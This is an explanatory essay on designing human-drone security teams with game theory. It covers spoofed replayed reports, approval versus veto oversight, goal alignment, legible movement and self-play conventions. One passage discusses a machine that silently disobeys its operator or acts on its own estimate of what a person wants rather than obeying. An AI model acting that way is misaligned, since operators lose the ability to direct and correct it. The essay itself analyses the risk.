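Listening to the controller wasn't the first officer's job, but the crew recovered because all three could hear the radio, knew what should come next, and could signal with a look that something was missing. A depot operator who sees a single marker for the intruder has no such backup if the software has already discarded the conflicting reports. But the cockpit episode lasted about a minute and a half, in a cooperative setting where nobody was listening in to learn the crew's habits or imitating the controller's voice.

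The example of the first officer's hand also shows how expectations speed up a trained team. An accomplice exploits this kind of habit by rattling the north fence.

### Players with private games

In *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, Part III, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues give each player a private version of the game, based on that player's beliefs about who is playing, what moves exist and what everyone wants. In ordinary game theory, players may be unsure of each other's positions or intentions, but they usually agree on what the game is. Here, each player works out a good strategy for their own version and revises that version when observations contradict it. The outcome depends on how all these strategies interact. The authors know of no earlier work that models players this way.

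For example, if the drones' private game doesn't allow the intruder to lie down in the long grass, they may conclude from an empty camera image that the intruder has left. This can happen even if their strategy is perfect for that game. The safe odds for the two gates have the same limitation, because their guarantee fails if the intruder can also cut through the fence between the gates.

A private game also has to include an assumption about who reacts to whom. Damm and colleagues illustrate this with a robot shepherd whose goal is to get a flock into a pen, preferably without spending energy. The sheep like to stay close to the shepherd. If the robot treats the flock's movements as fixed when choosing its own, it calculates that walking to the pen would use energy and achieve nothing, so it stays where it is. If it plans as a leader whose moves the flock will respond to, it walks to the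 pen and the sheep follow. At the depot, showing a drone on the west side to push the intruder east makes sense only if the software's game assumes that the intruder will react.

A player who knows little about the others can assume the worst. In another of their examples, an unmanned aircraft shares airspace with a human pilot in a strong wind, and both the pilot and the wind may be adversaries in the aircraft's private game. This makes the aircraft cautious, so it will miss chances to cooperate with a pilot who would have made room.

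Damm and colleagues also say that a designer may go back to treating several members as one player only if the members' beliefs differ just on irrelevant points and their choices don't contradict each other. A driver and a self-driving car don't meet these conditions if the car has detected a pedestrian, the driver hasn't, and the driver is about to take over.

### How one false report becomes a bad order

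The depot's operator and south drone can now go into the template. The intruder is actually at the treeline, 30 metres from the south gate.

| | Operator | South drone |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Commands the team | Guards the south gate |
| Goals, most important first | Injure nobody; protect the fence; save the drones | Hit nobody; obey the operator; cover the south gate; keep enough charge to land |
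| Capabilities | Reassign drones, call the guards | Fly at 10 metres per second, film, report |
| Health state | Tired, six hours into a shift | All systems working |
| Belief about the intruder | At the north fence (95% confident) | Possibly at the southern treeline (40% confident) |

Twelve minutes earlier, the third drone saw an accomplice at the north fence, correctly reported the sighting with 95% confidence, and then landed to recharge. The accomplice recorded the message and now sends it again. The depot's software doesn't check when a message was written, so a new marker appears on the operator's screen. The north drone is guarding its gate around the corner and can't see that stretch of fence.

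The software then has to reconcile this report with the south drone's sighting. Damm and colleagues propose "belief fusion", which settles conflicts between teammates by confidence level, so the software keeps the 95% report and removes the 40% sighting from the screen. In the operator's private game, the intruder is now beside the tanks with no drone in the way, and the best move is to send the south drone, 200 metres away. The drone goes because it ranks obeying the operator above covering its gate. The intruder watches it leave, runs, and touches the fence ten seconds later, when the drone is 100 metres away.

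The order was right for the game the operator thought was being played, so better training in tactics wouldn't have helped, but a check at the reflection layer might have. The south drone's sighting was 30 seconds old, and someone running at 3 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time, not 200. Either there were two people or one report was false, and either was a reason to keep the south gate covered. A check at the health layer would have caught the message more directly, because the drone that supposedly sent it was on its charger.

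The plausibility check works only if the software has kept the weaker report. Damm and colleagues note that machines with enough computing power can track several versions of the situation at once, while people tend to work with the one that fits best and switch when it fails. The screen could therefore show both possible positions and warn the operator when an order is good for one but disastrous for the other. The drone could also reply to the order with its own sighting before leaving, much as a pilot repeats an instruction to the controller.

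Damm and colleagues describe a similar failure in emergency response. After an explosion, a police station gets the wrong location for the site because its communication system has been tampered with. The station concludes that another station is nearer and will send its helicopter. Meanwhile, a hospital that knows the right location expects the first station to send helicopters it doesn't have. Neither the first station nor the hospital knows what the other believes.

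### Hazard analysis when the hazards are deliberate

Designers want to find such chains before an intruder does. For the cockpit case, Damm and colleagues use two established methods from safety engineering. A preliminary hazard analysis lists what could go wrong and rates each hazard by probability and severity. For example, they rate a total loss of radio contact in busy airspace as very unlikely but critical, and as a high risk overall. A hazard and operability study applies guide words, such as "no", "part of", "late" and "before", to each flow of information to work out what would happen if the flow deviated in that way. "Before", for instance, covers the case where a pilot acts on an expected clearance before getting it.

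The same guide words work for a position report at the depot. "No" suggests jamming, "part of" suggests a report that arrives without its time of writing, and "late" suggests the accomplice's recording.

The sample ratings in the cockpit analysis need some care, because misunderstandings between the pilots and mishearing the controller get the same probability and severity, yet only the misunderstandings count as a high risk. Damm and colleagues offer the table as an illustration and don't claim it is complete. They also warn that small hazards can combine into a disaster. On Air France flight 447, ice blocked a speed sensor and the autopilot switched off with no indication of why. The pilots diagnosed the problem differently and carried out incompatible procedures, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea.

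Rating hazards by how often they occur causes a deeper problem at the depot, because an intruder chooses which failures to cause. This is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy applied to safety. A jammed link may be very unlikely on an average night and almost certain on the night of a break-in. A more suitable rating would reflect how hard it is for the intruder to cause the failure and how much the team loses if it happens. Damm and colleagues suggest testing their models with attack scenarios in future work. They describe the model as abstract and without software tools, and offer it as a basis for discussion.

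### The Australian framework and a checklist

The Australian Army article *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* focuses on the opponent. In its framework, every agent repeats a cycle that follows the military sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The agent first identifies who and what matters in the situation, then estimates their states, including goals, morale and limitations, and what the others believe. It uses these estimates to construct a game, solves it and carries out the course of action that best serves its goals.

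In both frameworks, therefore, agents solve games built from their own imperfect beliefs. The Australian framework covers hierarchy in more detail. It treats command (setting the outcome to achieve) as a human function, but allows some machines to exercise control (coordinating forces towards that outcome). Each agent estimates whether the others are commanders or controllers as part of the state, and a machine can give a commander's goals extra weight when it solves its game. If its estimate of those goals is uncertain, its best action may be to ask, or to move to where it can observe the commander. At the depot, moving could mean leaving a gate, so it is better to state the goals clearly beforehand.

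The reference architecture is more useful than the Australian cycle for finding out why an estimate is wrong. The Australian cycle has no separate layers for checking plausibility or health, and it puts less emphasis on how a tired person reads a screen. According to the article, machines with modest onboard computers should be able to do most of the estimating, at least approximately, but deciding which machines need which estimates is a formidable challenge.

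Bengler and colleagues also draw on a list by Klein and colleagues of ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The list is more a checklist for behaviour than an architecture. It requires, among other things, that teammates can direct each other, make their status and intentions obvious, renegotiate goals, help manage each other's attention and limit the effort that coordination takes. A designer can apply it to the depot without solving any game. But it covers only the teammates, so a drone could satisfy it while making its intentions equally obvious to the intruder.

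### Four ways to divide the work

Once the team has been described, the designer can decide which layers to assign to the operator and which to the drones. There are four broad ways to divide them, and they differ most when the radio link fails.

| Arrangement | The operator | The drones | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers every drone | Keep themselves in the air | Hover or land |
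| Named tactics | Picks a tactic, such as "hold the south gate" | Choose their own movements within it | Continue the last tactic |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each proposed plan | Propose a plan and wait | Keep waiting, or repeat the last approved plan |
| Veto | Stops plans that look wrong | Act unless stopped | Act without a human check |

Direct control makes full use of a person's ability to improvise. An operator who sees the grass move can fly a drone over to look, even if nobody listed hiding among the intruder's possible moves. But a person can steer only one drone well at a time, and the final approach needs reports less than a second old. A two-second delay from the link and the operator's reactions adds 6 metres to the possible error, more than the distance at which a drone stops the intruder.

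Named tactics avoid that problem because the operator chooses a tactic between gates, where delays of several seconds matter less, and the drone steers by its own camera. A short command also gets through a poor link more easily than continuous steering signals. But the drone must interpret the command as the operator intends. If the operator uses "hold" to mean "stay at the gate" and the drone interprets it as "stop anyone near the gate", a decoy can lure the drone away while it carries out its order. Bengler and colleagues therefore require a shared vocabulary for each layer at which a team cooperates. Named tactics also limit the team to what somebody thought of in advance.

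#### What silence means

Approval and veto can use the same software and screen, but if the operator doesn't respond, a machine that needs approval does not act, while one subject to veto goes ahead. An opponent with a jammer can block the operator's response at will. Jamming stops a team that relies on approval from acting, and it leaves a team that relies on veto without the person who would have noticed a false report.

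Some illustrative numbers show how the choice depends on the quality of the plans. Suppose the wait for approval lets the intruder in on 10% of the occasions when the machine's plan was good. The operator recognises 80% of bad plans, and every bad plan that goes ahead fails. To keep things simple, assume that replacing a rejected plan costs no further time. If a share *w* of plans is bad, approval fails with probability

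0.1(1 − *w*) + 0.2*w*.

Under veto, good plans start at once and succeed. The operator still recognises 80% of the bad ones, but the drones are already moving, and the recall comes in time only half the time. Veto therefore fails with probability

*w*(1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6*w*.

When one plan in ten is bad, approval fails 11% of the time and veto 6%. When three in ten are bad, approval fails 13% of the time and veto 18%. The two fail equally often when one plan in five is bad (*w* = 1/5).

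The designer might measure *w* in trials with actors who wander at random, find that it is 10%, and choose veto. Once an intruder has learned what fools the software, *w* could be much higher, which would make veto the wrong choice. Veto is easier to justify for actions the operator can undo, such as moving a camera, than for taking the last drone away from a gate. The designer can also mix the two, so that a drone may close a gap by itself but needs approval to open one.

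#### One operator and many drones

The number of drones that one operator can manage depends on how long each drone can work without attention. If a drone needs 5 seconds of the operator's time and can then work alone for 20 seconds, one round takes 25 seconds and the operator can serve 25/5 = 5 drones. Named tactics can let drones work alone for longer, so one operator can manage more of them.

This calculation assumes that the drones need help one after another, but an opponent will try to make them need it at the same time. If three drones call at once, the third waits 10 seconds before the operator looks at it, which is long enough for the intruder to run the 30 metres to the fence. A team that looks well staffed on average can therefore fail under a coordinated attack, so the designer should work out how many drones the operator can handle at the worst moment.

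Human memory also limits how much an operator can track. Bengler and colleagues cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items, give or take two, in each store of working memory. Three drones, each with a position, task, battery level and link status, already make twelve items. Bengler and colleagues recommend showing the operator the most abstract description that is still useful, with the option to zoom in when something fails. "South side uncovered" is one item, and it is what the operator needs to act on. But as with the false report, a summary can hide the detail that would have shown it to be wrong.

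#### Handing over when the link fails

Losing communications forces a change of role in any team arrangement. A drone that was following orders has to choose its own actions, and its estimates become less certain every second. Damm and colleagues give the example of a system whose estimate of another car's speed is accurate only to within 0.8 metres per second, so its uncertainty about the car's position grows by 0.8 metres every second. An intruder is harder to track because they can run in any direction. If they run at 3 metres per second, they could be anywhere in an area with a radius of 60 metres 20 seconds after the last sighting. An order based on the last shared position should expire at about the time that area reaches a second gate.

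The designer must also decide who takes control. In Australian terms, the operator's command stays in force and one drone may take control under it. But if the link fails only partly, two drones may both take control, or each may leave it to the other, as the police station and the hospital did. A fixed order of succession helps, provided each drone can detect whether the one before it is still working.

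Some teams manage without a leader. Bengler and colleagues describe rescue workers who arrive at a disaster at different times and each take on the most urgent task still open. Their training and shared aims let them do this without spending time on negotiation. Drones could likewise each move to the most exposed stretch of fence that no other drone covers. But the drones, unlike the rescue workers, have an opponent, and an intruder who knows the rule can expose one stretch on purpose to draw a drone to it. The drones could make that harder by choosing between nearly equal gaps with a secret random method agreed in advance, like the shared coin.

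An intruder may also jam the link to force the handover. If the drones behave more predictably without the operator, the intruder will cut the link first. One defence is to rehearse the change of roles and give the drones a fallback strategy that is hard to exploit, even if it does a little worse on an ordinary night.

### What has faced a live opponent

Direct control has the longest record against people who fight back. The Australian article cites an estimate that simple remote-controlled drones carrying grenades raised the attrition rate of Iraqi government forces by up to 23% in the Battle of Mosul in 2016–17. The increase lasted until the other side introduced countermeasures. In the war in Ukraine, human pilots guide drones that increasingly home in on their targets by themselves, so the machine does part of the steering. These observations come from wars in which many other things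 changed at the same time, and they don't compare direct control with another way of dividing the work.

The evidence on the other arrangements is thinner. A Maryland experiment on tactic selection is relevant to command by named tactics and is discussed later with the decision aids. Neither the reference architecture nor the Australian framework includes a test of approval or veto against a live opponent. The architecture's most detailed case is the cockpit simulation, in which everyone wanted the aircraft to climb, and the Australian framework is still a concept that nobody has fully built.

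## Giving people and machines the same goals

In the false-report example, the south drone left its gate because it ranked obeying the operator above covering the gate. With the reverse ranking, it would have stayed and stopped the intruder, but it would also have stayed when the operator was right to send it elsewhere. The designer has to decide what goals each team member should have, and then check goal alignment, the degree to which teammates rank the possible outcomes the same way.

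Teammates may want different outcomes. A contractor who pays for every damaged drone may program the drones to keep well away from people, while the operator needs them close to the intruder. Teammates may want the same things but weigh them differently, as when the operator cares most about the fence and the drone's software gives most weight to catching the intruder. Even teammates who agree completely can fail to coordinate. The two teammates who had to meet at site A or B wanted the same result, but without a shared coin they could guarantee only half as much as with one, and no change to their goals would have helped.

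### Chase or screen

Suppose the operator steers one drone and a second drone chooses its own moves. Each drone can chase the intruder or screen the fence by staying between it and the intruder. The table scores each combination from 0 to 1 on capture and on protection. The operator gives capture a weight of 0.3 and protection 0.7, while the machine's weights are reversed. If both drones screen, the result is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75 to the operator.

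| Plan | Capture | Protection | Worth to the operator | Worth to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chase | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Both screen | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| One chases, one screens | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The operator and the machine each lose 0.20 by giving in to the other's plan. If they follow different plans, the operator loses 0.39 and the machine loses 0.31, so both should prefer following the same plan, even the other's, to insisting on their own.

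If they can see or hear each other, the split shouldn't last, because whoever notices it does better by joining the other. Chasing together and screening together are both equilibria. The trouble starts when a jammer cuts the link and both have to choose at once, each hoping that the other will give in. The game has a third equilibrium for this case, in which both choose at random. If the operator screens with probability *h*, the machine is indifferent between chasing and screening when

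0.75(1 − *h*) + 0.44*h* = 0.44(1 − *h*) + 0.55*h*,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.74. By the same calculation for the operator, the machine chases with probability 0.67. They then split 58% of the time, and the game is worth 0.49 to the operator and 0.52 to the machine. Either would have done better by accepting the other's plan every time.

Game theorists call this kind of loss the price of anarchy. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* defines it as the value lost at an equilibrium compared with a Pareto-optimal outcome, where nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Here the two values add up to 1.30 under either joint plan and to about 1.01 when both choose at random, so the price of anarchy is about 0.29. (Many authors give it as a ratio instead, which would be about 1.29.) If both chase when a shared coin lands heads and screen when it lands tails, they avoid the loss without changing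 their goals, and the game is worth 0.65 to each.

Agreement is harder to keep in the prisoner's dilemma, the article's example. Two prisoners each choose to stay silent or testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the silent one serves three years. Whatever the other does, testifying saves a prisoner a year, so both testify and each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent. They could promise each other silence beforehand, but each would still gain by breaking the promise. In the chase-or-screen game, nobody gains by breaking an agreement, so a short message is enough.

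The article therefore recommends that designers shape goals to keep the price of anarchy small even when teammates can't communicate. It describes combining standalone machines from industry as a particular risk, because their makers didn't choose the machines' goals with the rest of the team in mind.

The goals don't have to match exactly. If the machine gives capture a weight of *w*, it values chasing together at 0.4 + 0.5*w* and screening together at 0.9 − 0.5*w*. It ranks screening first whenever *w* is below 0.5, so the designer only needs to lower its weight from 0.7 to just under 0.5, not to the operator's 0.3. Even with identical weights, the two could get stuck in a joint chase, because if only one of them switched to screening, they would be split.

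An intruder can exploit a difference between the operator's weights and the autonomous drone's. If the intruder knows that the autonomous drone favours capture, an accomplice can lure it away by jogging slowly from the fence, while the operator's drone stays behind to screen.

### Finding out what the operator wants

The simplest method is to ask people about their goals beforehand. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), participants moved a slider before each mission to weigh saving a soldier's health against saving time. Setting a slider takes seconds, but it covers only the goals its designers thought to include, and people may choose differently under pressure.

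In inverse reinforcement learning, software observes what a person does and infers which goals would make those choices sensible. In Bhat and Shi's task, a soldier searches a series of buildings for gunmen. Before each building, the software recommends either sending in an armoured robot first, which is safe but slow, or going straight in. The software assigns a probability to every possible weight the soldier might place on health, and updates these probabilities after each choice.

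However, people sometimes follow advice because they trust it, whatever their own priorities are. In the model, therefore, a person accepts a recommendation outright with probability *t*, their level of trust, and otherwise chooses for themselves, usually picking the option they value more.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) simulates the task with a penalty of 10 points for an injury and 10 for the delay. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a gunman, and the software considers two kinds of person equally likely. A cautious person gives health a weight of 0.8 and time a weight of 0.2, so the weighted penalty is 2 points for sending the armoured robot and an average of 5.6 for going straight in. Choosing alone, this person sends the robot 97% of the time. A hurried person, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, faces penalties of 6 and 2.8 and sends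 it only 4% of the time.

| What the software sees | Probability that the person is cautious |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Advises going straight in, person sends the robot | 96% |
| Advises the robot, person agrees (*t* = 0.5) | 66% |
| Advises the robot, person agrees (*t* = 0.9) | 52% |

A person's disagreements with the software reveal a lot about their goals. An operator who trusts the software and approves every plan reveals almost nothing, so the software's estimate of those goals stays close to its initial guess.

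In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows the robot is watching and helps it learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it as a game in which the person and the robot both work towards the person's goals, but only the person knows what those goals are. Bhat and Shi summarise the main result: people may teach poorly if they act as they would alone. The best joint strategy can include deliberate teaching by the person and active learning by the robot. Fisac and colleagues worked out a version in which the person picks the actions that reveal most about their goals, and the robot interprets those actions with that in mind. At the depot, the operator could fly an exaggerated block to show that the fence comes first. An intruder who is watching will learn this too, so this kind of teaching is best done in a rehearsal, out of sight.

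The machine can also ask during play. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the operator having the weights 0.3 and 0.7, and 40% to the reverse. If it proposes screening without asking, the expected value to the operator is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67, compared with 0.75 if it asks first. Asking is worthwhile if the delay reduces the value by less than 0.08. If the first probability is 95%, asking adds only 0.01 before accounting for the delay, so the machine should probably not ask.

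Knowing the weights may still not be enough when teammates do separate jobs. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) points out that equal weights guarantee equal preferences in the building search because the person and the software choose between the same two actions. Separate jobs remove that guarantee, so the paper cites a "driver's test" by Brown, Schneider and Niekum that checks alignment directly. A depot designer could likewise put the drone in situations where a wrong goal would lead to a visibly wrong move, such as a chase that leaves a gate unguarded.

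### Experiments on adopting a person's priorities

Once a machine has estimated a person's weights, it can adopt them. Bhat and Shi tested whether this helps in two experiments with 54 students at the University of Michigan. Each participant played three missions of 40 buildings, using a different version of the software each time, with the order balanced across participants. The armoured robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points.

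One version of the software assumed that the participant shared its fixed weights. Another learned the participant's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still acted on its own weights. The third learned the participant's weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the software started from a good estimate based on earlier participants at the same university. In the second, with 24 people, it started by treating all weights as equally likely.

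| | Fixed weights | Learns, keeps its own weights | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good initial guess** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No initial guess** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
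| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With a good initial guess, adopting the person's weights brought no benefit. The only significant difference was that participants said they would rely less on the adaptive version than on the fixed one (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable. Without an initial guess, adaptation clearly raised trust and agreement and lowered workload. An earlier study of 12 engineering students by the same group, also without an initial guess, found the same pattern for trust and agreement.

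The second experiment compared the adaptive software with a weak alternative, though. The fixed version gave health and time equal weight, which always favours going straight in under the simulation's costs. Sending the armoured robot always costs 5, while going without it costs 5 only if a gunman is there. Bhat and colleagues explain that this is why the fixed version lost the trust of simulated people who cared more about health. Most participants probably cared more about health too. Average trust was 0.73 in the fixed software with a good guess, higher than the 0.65 for the adaptive software that had to start from nothing. The two experiments used different people, so these figures only hint that a designer should first find out what operators generally want and treat personal adaptation as a refinement.

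Team performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment. Participants could see the drone's estimate of the threat and the search times, which was usually enough for them to decide without the recommendation. The adaptive software mostly learned to recommend what participants would have done anyway. A machine teammate that acts on its own weights would do more to improve or worsen the result.

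In the simulations, a mismatch in goals did little harm to trust when 30% of the buildings held a threat but a great deal when 70% did. Trust could still be low when the person and the software were both extremely cautious, because the software planned for the average outcome while the simulated person judged each recommendation by its actual result. Whenever a building held no threat, the person saw using the armoured robot as a waste of time.

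None of this involved an opponent. The program placed gunmen at random in 23 of the 40 buildings, and they didn't react to the team's habits. An adaptive opponent could make empty buildings look dangerous to a cautious team and delay it at each one.

### When the person's goal is the mistake

Giving a machine a person's weights assumes that those weights are right. Some researchers think the person should sometimes adapt too. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that preferences change during joint work, so a machine that satisfies a user's current preference can harm the later result. For example, a clarifying question may annoy a user but prevent a mistake ten minutes later. They would judge a machine by the whole collaboration. Their paper draws on a workshop with 70 researchers and contains no experiment.

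In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) tested a task in which an AI has to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI sees only the nine squares around it, while a guide sees the complete map. When the guide and AI both adapted and developed a shared code for their messages, they succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. But the guide was a program designed to imitate a person, so the result doesn't show that people would adapt in this way. The one-sided version also lacked the code-learning and teaching components, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from adapting in both directions.

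When only the machine adapts, it can adopt goals that differ from the owner's, as in the chase-or-screen example. Suppose the depot's owner gives capture a weight of 0.3 and protection a weight of 0.7. After an embarrassing escape, the operator starts chasing at every opportunity. The software infers that capture now has a weight of 0.7 and adopts it, so the operator and machine chase together without disagreement. By the owner's weights, the result is worth 0.55, while screening would have been worth 0.75. A test of goal alignment between operator and machine would not detect this problem, because their goals match.

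It would be even worse for the machine to disobey without telling the operator. If it screened while the operator chased, the team would split, which is worth 0.36 to the owner. Bhat and Shi cite simulations by Milli and colleagues in which a robot served an irrational person better by acting on its estimate of what the person wanted than by obeying. That approach probably suits a robot that can do the whole job alone better than one that needs its teammate to follow the same plan.

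Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none. One way would be to let the owner limit how far the machine's weights can move. If the weight on capture were capped at 0.45, the drone would always propose screening. It would still join a chase if the operator insisted, because the chase would be worth about 0.63 to it and a split only 0.39.

The limit also protects against an opponent who manipulates what the machine learns from the operator. An accomplice could let the operator chase him on several harmless nights, giving the software plenty of evidence that this operator strongly prefers to chase. Updating the weights only between nights, after somebody has reviewed the evidence, would slow the manipulation and make it easier to notice.

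### Showing intent to one side and hiding it from the other

Even with the same goals, teammates need to know which plan the other has chosen. A machine can tell them through its movements, if these are legible. In a standard model by Dragan and colleagues, an observer considers a goal likely if the path so far has wasted little on the way to it. When every goal is equally far from the start and equally likely beforehand, the rule is

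probability of a goal ∝ exp(−(cost of the path so far + cost of the best route from here to the goal)).

A drone is 50 metres from each of two posts. One post is 40 metres north and 30 metres west of the drone, and the other is 40 metres north and 30 metres east. The drone is heading to the east post, and each 10 metres of flight carries a penalty of 1. Its first 10 metres already affect what an observer believes.

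| First 10 metres | Observer's probability for the east post | Total flight |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the post | 69% | 50.0 m |
| Due east, to show the goal | 77% | 54.7 m |
| Due north, to hide it | 50% | 52.4 m |

Showing the goal and hiding it both cost the drone a detour.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, studied whether legible movement helps a team. All the players were simulated agents. A leader knew the order in which the team had to deal with its targets, and a follower had to infer the next target from the leader's moves. The leader took the most efficient actions in one condition, while in the other its training rewarded actions that an observer would attribute to the true target rather than another.

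In the foraging game, which has no opponent, two agents had to meet at each of six food items to collect it. The team with the legible leader was significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes and about as fast on the other two. The follower recognised the next item up to one step sooner on grids of up to 8 × 8 squares, and between 8 and 17 steps sooner on larger ones, where the leader had more room to make its direction clear.

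The pursuit game had 2 hunters and 7 prey, with 200 simulated games for each kind of leader on each grid size.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Steps to catch all prey, efficient leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | about 90 | about 113 |
| 15 × 15 | about 135 | about 135 |
| 20 × 20 | about 315 | about 315 |

The follower identified the next prey 1 to 2.5 steps sooner on the two smaller grids, but no sooner on the largest, where it needed about 41 steps in either condition. Faria and colleagues think that in a large space, the time a leader spends signalling lets the prey bunch together, while an efficient leader goes straight for the capture.

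The study didn't test the conflict between showing intent to a teammate and hiding it from an opponent. The prey kept as far as they could from every hunter and didn't try to work out which of them was the next target, so they could benefit from the leader's detours but not from the information the detours carried. Faria and colleagues recognise that transparency could give the opponent time to organise. They propose a leader that switches between legible and efficient movement, for example by signalling while the prey are scattered and stopping when they start to cluster, but leave testing it to future work.

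A designer can estimate the trade-off for a particular game. Suppose a teammate misreads an efficient drone on 30% of nights and a legible one on 10%, and the intruder gets through half of the resulting gaps. Legible movement reduces break-ins from 15% to 5% of nights. It is worthwhile if the intruder gains fewer than 10 extra break-ins per hundred nights from reading the drone's intent. That seems likely with a casual thief, but may not be if the thief has studied the drones for weeks.

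People don't always perform better when they know more about a teammate's intentions. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) describes a game in which a person and an AI had to reach the same goal, each in their own environment. In an experiment with 300 online workers, an AI trained with a model of what people believe about its intentions did better than one trained only with a model of how they behave. But according to *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved people's perception of the collaboration, not the team's performance. The game in the 2024 study had no opponent who could have used the same signals.

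### Teammates with partly different interests

Sometimes a designer can't remove a conflict of interest, for example when a team's drones belong to different firms. Researchers call a team mixed-motive when its members gain from working together but each could also gain at the others' expense. They often study such teams with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to "cooperate" (the equivalent of staying silent) or "defect" (the equivalent of testifying).

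In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a version with 234 people, most of whom knowingly played against the language model GPT-5.2. Both players earned 30 points a round if they cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

A match lasts five rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns about 150 points, while defecting in the first round against a partner who then never cooperates again earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Cooperation can therefore be stable, but so can mutual defection, and the players have to settle on one of them. Repetition thus turns the conflict of interest partly into a coordination problem, which the players can solve by talking.

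People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to the AI and in 84% when they could chat once before each match. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another human than with the AI, although this gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three of the seven matches. Anwar and Georgalos think one conversation was enough because the AI was predictable. It opened with cooperation in at least 90% of matches and rarely defected first, so people rarely needed another chat to restore cooperation.

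This contrasts with earlier findings of a "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos note that the penalty is clearest in one-off games without communication, where people expect a machine to be as cooperative as a person but exploit it more readily. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) also studied language-model agents that could talk with people before a prisoner's dilemma. Patten and Li, in *Effects of Interoceptive Inference in Mixed-Motive Human-Robot Teams*, found that symbolic displays of a robot's internal state may not be enough to stop people from exploiting it.

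When participants could chat every round, they also used different strategies with AI and human partners. The most common strategy with the AI was unconditional cooperation, which fitted 40% of participants, compared with 15% of those who had a human partner. With a human, the most common was tit for tat, which repeats the partner's last move. These estimates are uncertain because hardly anyone defected, and the two strategies look alike when nobody defects. Participants carried out their threats to punish a defection only about half the time. If operators are equally forgiving, an intruder who takes control of one drone may have some time before anyone reacts to its behaviour.

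Lasting misalignment may damage trust even in teammates who cooperate. *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams*, a summary of a project that used an online game about shared resources, reports that teams whose motives were aligned at the start kept cooperating. It also reports that in persistently misaligned teams, even the cooperative players eventually got low trust ratings, but it gives no figures.

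In all these games, the only adversary was the partner. An outside opponent gives teammates a common reason to cooperate, but can also make selfishness more harmful. Suppose each drone at the depot gets credit for saving its own battery. If an intruder walks back and forth between two sectors, each drone scores better when the other responds, and eventually neither may go. The designer can remove that incentive by scoring both drones on whether the fence stays untouched and counting battery charge only as far as the team will need it later in the night.

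## Choosing a machine teammate that people can play with

Scoring every drone on whether the fence stays untouched gives them all the same goal, but they can still misread each other's signals, and a drone and its operator can misread each other's too. How well a machine plays with people depends largely on the partners it trained with.

### How self-play creates private conventions

The programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. They practised mainly through self-play, which means that the other players in training are copies of the program. Training repeats a short cycle:

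1. The program starts with a policy, which gives every possible action a probability in each situation. At first these probabilities are close to random.
2. Copies of the program play many games with the current policy.
3. The training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of the rest.
4. The copies switch to the new policy and play again, often for millions of games.

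Suppose two drones learn this way to work without a radio. An intruder is equally likely to go north or south. The first drone can see which way it is going, but can signal only by dipping its left or right wing. The second drone sees the dip and flies to one of the two gates. The team scores 1 if the second drone picks the correct gate and 0 if not.

The dips mean nothing at first. Suppose the first drone happens to dip left on 55% of the nights when the intruder goes north and 45% of the nights when the intruder goes south. After a left dip, the second drone is right 55% of the time if it flies north, so training makes it fly north more often. That makes a left dip more rewarding for the first drone when the intruder goes north. The two changes reinforce each other until a left dip always means north and the team scores 1 every night.

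If the early random choices had gone the other way, a left dip would have come to mean south, and the team would have scored just as well. A designer who takes one drone from each of two separate training runs therefore gets a pair that either always succeeds or always fails, with an average score of 1/2, which the second drone could match by guessing. With *k* gates and *k* signals there are *k*! possible conventions. Two conventions picked at random agree on an average of one gate, however many gates there are, so a mixed pair scores 1/*k* on average. With five gates there are 120 conventions, and drones that score 1 with their own training partners average 0.2 with each other. An operator who joins such a team is no better off than a drone from another training run.

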